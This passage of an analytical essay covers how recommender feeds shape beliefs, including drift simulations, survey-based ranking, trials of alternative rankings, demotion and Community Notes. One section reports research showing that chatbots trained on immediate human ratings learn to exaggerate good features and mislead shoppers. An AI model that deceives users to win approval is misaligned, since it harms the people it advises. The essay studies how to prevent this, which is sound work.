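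*Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) models in more detail how people respond to recommendations. Each simulated user has a resistance, γ, which is the chance that they ignore the recommendations and choose from the whole catalogue. When they do use the recommendations, their inertia, δ, is the chance that they follow the system's scores instead of their own tastes. With γ at 0.2 and δ at 0.5, a user follows the system's scores on 40% of steps. A small random factor represents other influences, such as a friend's suggestion. The study simulates each user 50 times from the same history, with 100 choices per run, to show many possible paths.

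They propose two measures of drift. One is the change in the share of a user's items that belong to a target category, such as harmful content:

share in history and simulation combined − share in history alone

If 2 of the patient's first 100 videos were alarming and 18 of the next 100 were, the result would be 20/200 − 2/100, or 8 percentage points. Because 20/200 includes the first 100 videos, this is only half the difference between 2% and 18%.

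The other measure is based on how users move between items. With harmful and neutral items, it equals

P(H | H) · P(H | N) − P(N | N) · P(N | H)

where P(H | N), for example, is the chance that a random path starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one. If 80% of paths from harmful items and 30% of paths from neutral ones end on harmful items, the score is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. A positive score means that the paths tend towards harmful content.

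Coppolillo and colleagues report that their framework can detect and quantify drift in synthetic data. But the tastes that guide a simulated user's own choices stay fixed, so the measures capture changes in what the user consumes, not in what the user wants or believes. A company could use the framework to predict that a new ranking would show the patient more alarming videos, but not whether he would believe them.

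Newer simulators use language models to play the user. These models can generate reasons for their choices, and in principle researchers could ask them factual questions before and after a simulated feed. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) lists four criteria for comparing such simulators: how well they match real data and causal responses, how easily researchers can control them, whether they generate reasons, and whether their actions reflect real behaviour. Researchers can also make a simulated user's memory fade faster to imitate changing interests.

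There are several reasons to be cautious about simulated users. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language-model simulators still deviated systematically from human behaviour when choosing items, stating preferences and giving feedback. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns that it is usually hard to tell why a simulated user made a choice. It also cites evidence that language models can give biased answers depending on a user's language, education or culture. A simulated 58-year-old patient might therefore behave like a stereotype.

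Simulated users can also be too agreeable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examines a widely used test in which a language model plays a customer with an assigned goal. The customer can't decide against the goal and ends the conversation only once it is met, so the test can't show whether a real customer would have walked away. A simulated patient would have a similar flaw if his instructions fixed how easily videos could persuade him.

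According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), few studies directly compare simulated and real users in interactive settings. A simulator that predicts users' clicks well could still mispredict their beliefs.

A more demanding test would be to predict the result of a randomised experiment. For example, a good simulator should predict that switching on X's algorithm in 2023 would move users' political views by about 0.12 standard deviations, and that switching it off would have almost no effect. Published results may already be in a language model's training data, so researchers would need to record its predictions before a new experiment ends. To test predictions about beliefs, they would also have to ask real users factual questions during that experiment.

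## Training recommenders on later judgements

A simulated user is only a guess about what a real person will think later. A company could instead wait, ask real people, and train its recommender on their answers. After his heart attack, the patient might have given the statin videos one star, and a recommender trained on that rating could have learned to rank them lower.

### From a survey answer to a ranking

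The company first picks users at random and asks each of them, say a month after they watched a video, whether they are glad they watched it. It then fits a model that predicts the answer from what it knows about the user and the video. The model can predict answers for everyone, including people the company never asked, and the ranking score gets a third term:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · (expected watch time) + w₃ · P(click) · (predicted later rating)

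The rating runs from −1 (the user wishes they hadn't watched) to 1 (the user is glad they did). The third term includes P(click) because users can only regret videos they opened.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) calls this kind of extrapolation a reasonable alternative when a platform lacks a user's survey answers, because the predictions still rest on what some users explicitly said. It also suggests asking small groups of users to deliberate at length about what the recommender should optimise, and applying their conclusions to everyone.

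Large platforms already do most of this, but without a long delay. YouTube checks the model that predicts viewers' star ratings against survey responses held out of the training data. According to Search Engine Journal, a YouTube executive, Beaupré, told an interviewer that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do. Mozilla argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how much weight YouTube gives the survey predictions.

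PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta asks a random sample of people watching Reels, Facebook's short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" They answer on a five-point scale. Meta says in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that a model trained on the answers showed people more niche, high-quality videos and raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, Meta also claims that its recommendations now match users' true interests more than 70% of the time, up from 48.3%.

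That would be a large improvement on the question Meta asked. But the patient was very interested in statins and muscle pain, so he would have given the videos the highest rating. Using these answers also did not lower engagement for Meta, whereas adding a term for later regret might well lower it.

### Sparse, biased and late answers

Very few people answer surveys. Cunningham and colleagues list the quantity and quality of data among the barriers to using signals other than engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews methods for dealing with the shortage. Some systems fill in the missing answers by learning how behaviour relates to satisfaction. Others treat satisfaction as a rare reward and split it into smaller, more frequent rewards. The paper warns that most of these methods still depend on behaviour as a proxy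 for satisfaction or on strong causal assumptions. If a model learns that people who finish a video are usually satisfied with it, it will predict that the patient was satisfied too.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a company asks 10,000 users about a video they watched, and 30% regret watching it. If 2% of those with regrets answer, and 6% of the others do, the company gets 60 regretful answers out of 480 and estimates that 12.5% of users regret the video. It could give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older users, but this doesn't help if the decision to answer depends on regret. Some of the people with the strongest regrets may have deleted the app. Testing the model on held-back responses, as YouTube does, wouldn't reveal this problem, because those responses also come from people who answered.

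Delay also adds noise. A typical user of the Chinese platform in the sleep-reminder experiment watches about 3,600 videos a month, so users asked later about one of them will often guess. They can more easily answer a question about the whole month, but that gives only one rating for all 3,600 videos.

Ranking also magnifies prediction errors, because the top videos tend to be ones the model has overrated. Suppose 1,000 candidate videos would all earn three stars, but the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. The highest prediction would then be about four stars.

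### When more engagement means less value

These answers are worth collecting only if engagement is a poor guide to what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even if a company cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away.

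Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and counts only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another one, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average,

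items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. If the value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Total watched | Value to the user |
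|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a company kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow from 10 items to 15, and then the user would quit. Engagement would peak at the point where the user gets no value from the app. But longer sessions can also mean that the user is getting more value. If p were 0 and the user stayed interested for 14 items, the value would be 7 instead of 1, and the company couldn't distinguish the two cases by session length.

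Engagement can rise without a matching rise in value even when content isn't moreish, because people also watch more when it takes them longer to get what they came for, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. Moreish content can also be worth watching, since the content that tempts system 1 may satisfy system 2 as well.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using sparse survey answers to diagnose the problem rather than to rank every video. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish, and the company could help people stop. The company could also ask people how much they want to watch. In the table, wanting 10 items and watching 14 implies a moreishness of 0.8. Minimising the gap between desired and actual viewing would be a bad goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has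 no gap either.

This model explains regret about an evening spent on the app better than regret about a decision. It assumes that system 2, the user's thoughtful side, can accurately estimate what it gets from the app. The patient researched his medicine deliberately, so his system 2 chose the videos, and the model would count each one he wanted as a benefit.

### Correcting the recommender by hand

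Users might try to solve the problem themselves by ignoring what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight this takes. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She chooses deliberately whether to start a song, but how long she keeps listening depends on impulse. She listens to the singer's songs for longer, so a recommender that maximises engagement recommends them over calm music.

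She can teach it otherwise by refusing the singer's songs, but then she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. When other users' behaviour pushes the recommender strongly towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if

her planning horizon > r(calm) ÷ [r(calm) − r(singer)]

where r is the reward she gets from each kind of music. If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, she has to plan more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9.5, she has to plan more than 20 ahead. Users who don't plan that far give in and listen to whatever the recommender prefers.

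Shirali finds that a button that takes a little effort to press can reduce this burden, because the listener can show her disinterest without giving up the singer entirely. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, calm music keeps her listening half as long as the singer does, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 0.5. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.25.

Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them. The patient thought the statin videos were good for him, so he would have used any such button to get more of them.

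### Giving feedback after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case closer to the patient's, in which someone is pleased with advice because they don't yet know it is wrong. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot tells her that a certain model has it, so she rates the chatbot highly and buys the television, then discovers that it does not have 8K. Her rating reflected how well she expected the purchase to go, and the chatbot had created that expectation. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for exaggerating good features and leaving out bad ones.

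Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. The chatbot advises a shopper, played by a larger language model.
2. The shopper chooses one of three products, or none.
3. A "world model", which is also a language model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has 8K.
4. The shopper rates the chatbot, knowing the outcome.

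The world model can simulate outcomes without taking the chatbot's advice as input. Its simulations may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying, so training no longer rewards it for raising false hopes.

The chatbot could see all the facts about each product, while the shopper had to ask. Liang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 comparisons, each between two conversations. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's requirement. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0. The table gives the results for one of their chatbots, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

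| When the simulated shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Simulated shoppers loved the chatbot produced by ordinary training, but it usually led them to bad purchases. Training with hindsight helped even when a small, less accurate model simulated the outcomes. It also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, another model averaged 44% accuracy in its original version, 43% after ordinary training and 50% after training with hindsight.

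Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep or return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
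| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The participants were shopping for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers gave them, so their regret was probably mild. The study gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so anyone the chatbot talked out of a suitable product never found out, and their purchase score was 0 instead of a loss. The patient made this kind of mistake when the videos talked him out of a drug that was good for him.

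### From shopping advice to a feed

The argument about expectations also applies to feeds. During the six weeks, the patient's opinion of the videos depended on a belief he had formed by watching them, so training a recommender on that opinion would reward videos that frighten people convincingly.

The method itself would be harder to transfer. The shopping simulation had a table of facts to check each purchase against, and each conversation led to one decision. The patient's feed showed him thousands of videos, and the company never saw his decision. A world model would have to predict which videos affected his choice and what stopping a statin does to a man like him. If it had learned about statins from the same exaggerated claims, it would predict that staying on the drug would cripple him. Training would then still reward the recommender for frightening him, even though the recommender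 would have no incentive to deceive the world model.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, the comparison between two ways of behaving can be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9 per month, the possible error is 6.6 times the range of monthly rewards after three months, and 0.7 times after two years. For the patient, three months of hindsight could be worse than useless. If his legs had stopped aching by then and his heart was still fine, he would have endorsed the videos even more strongly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with complex, drawn-out consequences will need more adaptive simulations.

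### Asking people to look back

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) propose showing real users a summary of what the platform recommended and how they used it over the past month. After some time to reflect, users would rate how happy they are with what the summary shows or how well it matches their goals. According to Stray and colleagues, some technology companies have used versions of this idea, sometimes under the name "the regret test", which the paper attributes to Eyal (2018).

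A monthly summary could show users a pattern they miss when rating videos one at a time. A patient might reasonably give five stars to each of ten honest testimonies about muscle pain, but become suspicious on reading "40 videos about statin side effects, none about their benefits". He could also take that line as proof that he had researched the subject thoroughly. His reaction would depend largely on whether the summary included what was missing.

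Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research group calls a rough note, describes a hypothetical recommender designed to produce feeds people would still be happy with weeks later. Users would rate items a few days after seeing them and occasionally give a longer interview. The interviews would serve as the reference for a model that predicts endorsement from more easily collected data. The system would also record what users are drawn to and when they would rather have done something else, so that it doesn't over-optimise any single measure.

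Forethought acknowledges that people may not be able to judge accurately, in hindsight, which content was useful to them. A good system also needs a lot of data about long-term preferences, but people may not provide it until the system is already good. Forethought suggests starting with users who want the product enough to tolerate clunky questions. It also notes that platforms that depend on advertising have little reason to help, so the recommender might have to be an add-on that filters existing feeds or an entirely new service.

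### Users who are still misled

A person who still believes a false claim will endorse the item they learned it from, however long the company waits to ask. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The recommender could then be rewarded for keeping people misled, which is a reason to combine later ratings with a penalty on the shifts it induces.

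Later ratings can make the patient's feed worse. Before any survey term was added, the cardiologist's explanation scored 0.10, with a click probability of 4%, and the leg video scored 0.40, with a click probability of 10%. Suppose the weight w₃ is 4 and viewers later rate the explanation at 0.8. The leg video's score then depends on what its viewers know when they answer the survey.

| How the company collects ratings of the leg video | Average rating | Leg video's score | Explanation's score |
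|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a month later, with viewers still misled | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Informs viewers first, and 60% accept the correction | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Informs viewers first, and counts only those who accept it | −1 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The table assumes that viewers who accept the correction rate the leg video −1 and that the others still rate it 0.8. In the first row, the survey term increases the leg video's lead from 0.30 to 0.49.

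The most promising reply to this objection is to inform people before asking them. The company would have to inform only a sample, because its model could then predict what everyone else would say if they knew the facts. However, if 60% of viewers accept the correction, the leg video still ranks above the explanation, and about 68% would have to accept it to reverse the order. Counting only the ratings of those who accept it solves this, but it also lets the company discard the opinions of people who disagree with it. That is defensible for a settled question, such as how often statins cripple people, but much less so for a disputed one. Even people who accept a correction may keep reasoning from the false claim, so some informed ratings will still be too high.

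A company could also rely on experts instead of users. YouTube has human evaluators judge whether videos and channels are inaccurate or misleading, consults doctors about health content, and trains models to apply similar judgements to all its videos. These scores can override clicks and surveys. YouTube says that after it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time US viewers spent watching those recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. This approach works well for flat-earth videos, but evaluators who judge videos or channels separately could approve all ten honest testimonies. They would also have to judge what a typical viewer would conclude from the series.

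Outcome data, such as missed refills, don't depend on what the patient believes. But even under ideal conditions, detecting the whole series' effect on whether patients stopped their medication took 1,900 patients per group, so a company can't use refills to rank individual videos. It could use them to help check whether videos with high predicted ratings tend to lead to bad decisions, but it would need access to users' medical records, which many would reasonably refuse.

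The remaining reply is to compare people who saw the videos with similar people who saw something else. But asking both groups only whether they are satisfied may not show which feed was better. If 90% of the viewers who stopped taking statins are glad they stopped, and 90% of the non-viewers who kept taking them are glad they continued, the two feeds look equally good.

Having both groups rate the same summary of the statin videos would be more useful. Suppose viewers give it 4.5 stars and non-viewers give it 2. The gap suggests watching the videos changed people's judgement, but Bob's piano lessons could produce the same gap. The company could then give both groups the same medical facts and ask them to rate the summary again. If the viewers' rating drops to 2, their approval probably depended on the false belief. If it stays at 4.5, they may have rejected the facts or value something else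 about the videos, such as hearing from other people whose legs hurt.

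## Changing what feeds show and what users control

A platform can change a feed without waiting for users' later judgements. It can move certain posts down, attach corrections to them, or let users control what they see. Researchers have tested all three, but the largest trials measured attitudes towards the other political party and provided little evidence about false beliefs.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

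Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They chose two of the rankings themselves and took three from a competition among other academics. They randomly assigned each of their 9,386 US participants to one ranking or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts a platform sent, passed them to the researchers' server and displayed the altered list. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

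| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization | Platform experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
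| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that pass the usual 5% significance test. The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends in each party. On a 100-degree scale of warmth, the average gap between people's own party and the other was about 40 degrees. The new rankings narrowed it by 1.5 degrees, which on its own just missed significance. Stray and colleagues compare this reduction with the gap's long-term growth of about 0.6 degrees a year, which would make it equal to two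 and a half years of growth.

The trial had ten main outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by ten. The decline in platform experience passes this stricter test, but the fall in polarization doesn't. The experience questions asked, for example, whether people had recently learned something useful or connected meaningfully with someone on the platform. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing, and admits that the team had no real cycle of user testing.

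Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 12 seconds on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 19 seconds on X (about 11%). These percentages are large because participants spent little time on the sites in the tracked browser. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking needn't conflict with a business built on engagement. The increase on X fits that conclusion, but a 7% loss on Facebook would be much larger than the gain from Kuaishou's new system.

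The result on news knowledge matters most for beliefs. Participants judged whether five recent headlines were true. The researchers had altered two or three of them to be false. Add News, which put credible reporting into people's feeds, didn't raise their scores, and the estimate rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. Perhaps people already knew the biggest stories, or the inserted posts covered other stories because the ranking matched posts to each user's interests.

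The effect also differed by party. Across the five rankings, participants who weren't Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than the control group, while Democrats showed no significant change. This was one of 24 subgroup comparisons, but the difference between the two groups was almost four times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce even in 24 attempts. The result deserves a follow-up, because a ranking that makes people friendlier would not be worth using if it also made them less well informed.

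Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and stayed in the sample. The new rankings can't have caused the early dropout, because everyone saw ordinary feeds for at least the first two weeks. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January, after three to four months of altered feeds. Treated and control participants answered the later surveys at similar rates, but the people who stayed could still differ between the groups.

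The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and people could take part if they did at least 30% of their social media use there. Participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably diluted the effects.

Pooling the five rankings gave the trial enough statistical power to detect an effect as small as 0.027. But a platform would have to choose one ranking, and the trial can't show which is best. All five rankings were estimated to reduce polarization, although three of the individual estimates are indistinguishable from zero.

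Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because it would reach phones and give creators a reason to post more constructively. Creators might also learn to imitate what the classifiers score highly. The team had to drop a score for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments. Telling a personal story is one of six things that raise a post's rank under Uprank Bridging. A sincere, compassionate account of muscle pain on statins would probably rank higher, so the patient could have seen more of the testimonies that misled him.

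### A week with less hostility

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a shorter and more concentrated trial. Piccardi and colleagues followed 1,256 US users of X for ten days in summer 2024 and altered their feeds for the last seven. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, and a second added more of them.

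People whose feeds pushed these posts down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group and became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. Those in the second experiment saw 23% more and became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

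The 2.1-degree figure is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, whereas the 1.5-degree figure from the longer trial is the change in the gap between the two parties, which includes some cooling towards people's own side. The difference between the trials is therefore larger than the figures suggest. Part of it may come from how much of the altered feed participants saw, because Piccardi and colleagues told theirs to use X only on the web, where the extension worked. Both teams took their last measurements during the treatment or the day after it, so neither trial shows how long the change lasts once the old feed returns.

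The preprint found no significant effect on time spent or likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports that both were slightly lower among people with cleaner feeds.

### Demoting misleading posts

Demotion lowers a post's score without removing the post. Platforms use it for borderline content, which comes close to breaking their rules. In the test that Kalimeris and colleagues describe, Facebook multiplied the scores of borderline nudity by 0.1. The same multiplier would lower the leg video's score from 0.40 to 0.04, placing it below the cardiologist's explanation, which scores 0.10.

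YouTube's own figure of a 70% fall in watch time suggests that demotion can reduce exposure a lot, and the reduction lasts as long as the rule does. Demotion's effect on beliefs is much less certain. Removing posts from repeatedly flagged sources for three months, a stronger measure than demoting them, produced no measurable change in belief among Facebook or Instagram users.

Which content a platform demotes probably matters. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites research by Jalbert and Wack in which removing plausible false content was uniquely effective at reducing belief in conspiracies. But ordinary people asked what to moderate prioritised implausible content, which is also easier for classifiers and fact-checkers to recognise. The ten honest testimonies about muscle pain would not be obvious candidates for demotion.

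A platform could instead limit how many videos about one drug it shows a person in a week. It could do this without judging individual videos, and the limit would have broken up the patient's series of forty. The limit would also apply to good medical explanations unless the platform exempted them, and to do that it would have to judge individual videos.

### Prompting people to think about accuracy

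With an accuracy prompt, people rate the accuracy of an unrelated headline, or say how important it is to share accurate content, before they decide whether to share something. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), this reduces the sharing of false political headlines relative to true ones, apparently because people often share without thinking about accuracy. The paper also tests prompts on entertainment headlines. Most feeds are full of entertainment posts, and people may care more about whether these are amusing than whether they are accurate.

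*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites evidence that simple prompts have reduced the spread of false information on social media at scale. Their effect on sharing overall looks small. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates in a simulation that prompts lead to 0.3 fewer retweets per user, and finds that they have less effect than prebunking, which warns people about misleading techniques in advance. The simulation counts all retweets, so it can't show how many retweets of false information prompts prevent.

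Inattention only partly explains why people share false headlines. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) describes research in which people knowingly shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false.

A prompt works by directing attention just before a decision, so a platform would probably have to keep repeating it, and people might learn to ignore it. It would have done little for the patient, because he was already thinking hard about whether the videos were accurate and could be misled without sharing anything.

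### Notes written by other users

X's Community Notes programme lets enrolled users write a note on a misleading post and rate each other's notes. Meta has modelled its own programme on it. As *Community Notes* (2025) explains, a simple majority can't get a note published. An algorithm uses the raters' voting histories to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. In simplified form, it models each rating as

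rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where μ is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The algorithm infers fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that often resembles left and right, from past votes. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support that those positions can't explain, and X shows the note if iₙ is high enough.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters call a note helpful and 20 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The note has 80% approval, but the raters' politics fully explain their ratings, so iₙ is low. A second note that 70% of each side calls helpful has lower approval but a higher iₙ, so it is more likely to appear.

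*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compares noted posts with weighted combinations of similar posts without notes. In Wack and colleagues' main estimates, notes reduced new reposts by 46% and new likes by 44% in the 48 hours after they appeared. They reduced reposts by about 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Notes added within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those added after 47 hours had almost no effect.

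Wack and colleagues report that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever got a public one, and they cite an average delay of 26 hours. If a post already has 80% of the reposts it would otherwise get when the note appears, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% reduces the total by about 9%. Across all posts with a proposed note, the reduction would be just over 1%, assuming that posts with and without a public note are equally popular.

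Other estimates vary. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), X and Meta don't automatically demote a post that receives a note, and a note can even draw attention to the post. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) finds that people whose misleading posts receive notes keep their followers.

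Readers who see a note identify misleading posts more accurately. But this is weak evidence of what they will believe months later, because misinformation can keep influencing people after it has been corrected (the continued influence effect).

In principle, notes suit content that misleads without being false, because they can supply what a post leaves out. A note on the *Chicago Tribune* headline could have added that nobody had established why the doctor died. But Wack and colleagues found that the harder a claim was to check, the less likely its note was to become public, so notes were least likely to appear where they would be most useful. They examined about 2,250 vaccine posts with proposed notes and asked 382 survey participants how plausible each claim seemed and how hard it would be to check. The researchers think volunteers skip notes that take effort to evaluate. They didn't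 randomise difficulty, so claims that are hard to check may also differ in other ways.

### Buttons, resets and rankers from elsewhere

Users can also try to correct a feed themselves. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons with nearly 23,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube a different signal, or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Compared with sending no signal, "Not interested" prevented 11% of recommendations that resembled rejected videos, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Blocking one channel does little, however, when many others make the same claim.

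TikTok's "Not Interested" button may work better. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's history into several new accounts to compare different reactions from the same starting point. Over the next 200 videos, marking videos on the topic "Not Interested" usually reduced how much of it appeared more than skipping them did, even though the accounts watched each video before marking it. The button is hard to find because users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

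In the last stage, some accounts resumed watching the topic, and it dominated many of their feeds again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. A recommender should respond to renewed interest, but someone trying to quit betting might want one lapse to count for less than 50 earlier refusals.

Such findings can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests three years later and found significant changes. It also found that TikTok may have ignored simulated users' explicit actions in some tests.

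TikTok also offers keyword filters and a way to refresh the feed. Kaplan and colleagues note that nobody fully understands how well these work. Refreshing the feed could have interrupted the patient's series of statin videos, but it wouldn't have changed his belief, and he would probably have rebuilt the feed by watching the next statin video to the end. A filter for "statin" would also have hidden the cardiologist.

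Newer controls let users make requests in words. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) describes an Instagram feature that shows users the topics the system predicts they like and lets them edit the list. On Threads, users can temporarily change their feed by posting a request that begins "Dear Algo".

A third-party ranker replaces the platform's ranking with someone else's. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did this, but it could rank only posts the platform had already sent and those the extension had collected itself. Third-party rankers can do more on open networks such as Bluesky. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how researchers can run trials on these networks without a company's help, and notes that developers are also building alternative algorithms for consumers. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are working on one such project,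 GreenEarth. It would let Bluesky users choose or create their own prosocial feeds, though the users who choose calmer feeds may be those who need them least.

### What people ask for and what they use

In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But people who already like the algorithm may use social media more, which would explain the poll equally well.

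The feeds people use seem to differ from the ones they say they prefer. On X, about three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' sample were on the algorithmic feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a click. The stated preferences come from a different sample, but the default surely explains some of the gap. Platforms also have an interest in keeping that default. In the simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, a chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average, though engagement rose in a third of the runs.

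Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, considers a chronological feed "much worse", Schoon (2026) reports in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*. He was responding to Australia's plans, which Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes as a possible test case for other countries. Mosseri does accept that users have lost control, saying in Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that following accounts shaped people's experience until recommendations took over. The article predicts that hardly anyone will use the new topic list but gives no usage figures. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which few people adopted such controls because they were hard to use and people doubted they worked.

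A rarely used control can still help the people who need it, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder who wants no diet videos. But it can't protect many people from plausible misinformation, because they have to suspect a problem before they look for the control.

### Whether redesign is just another influence

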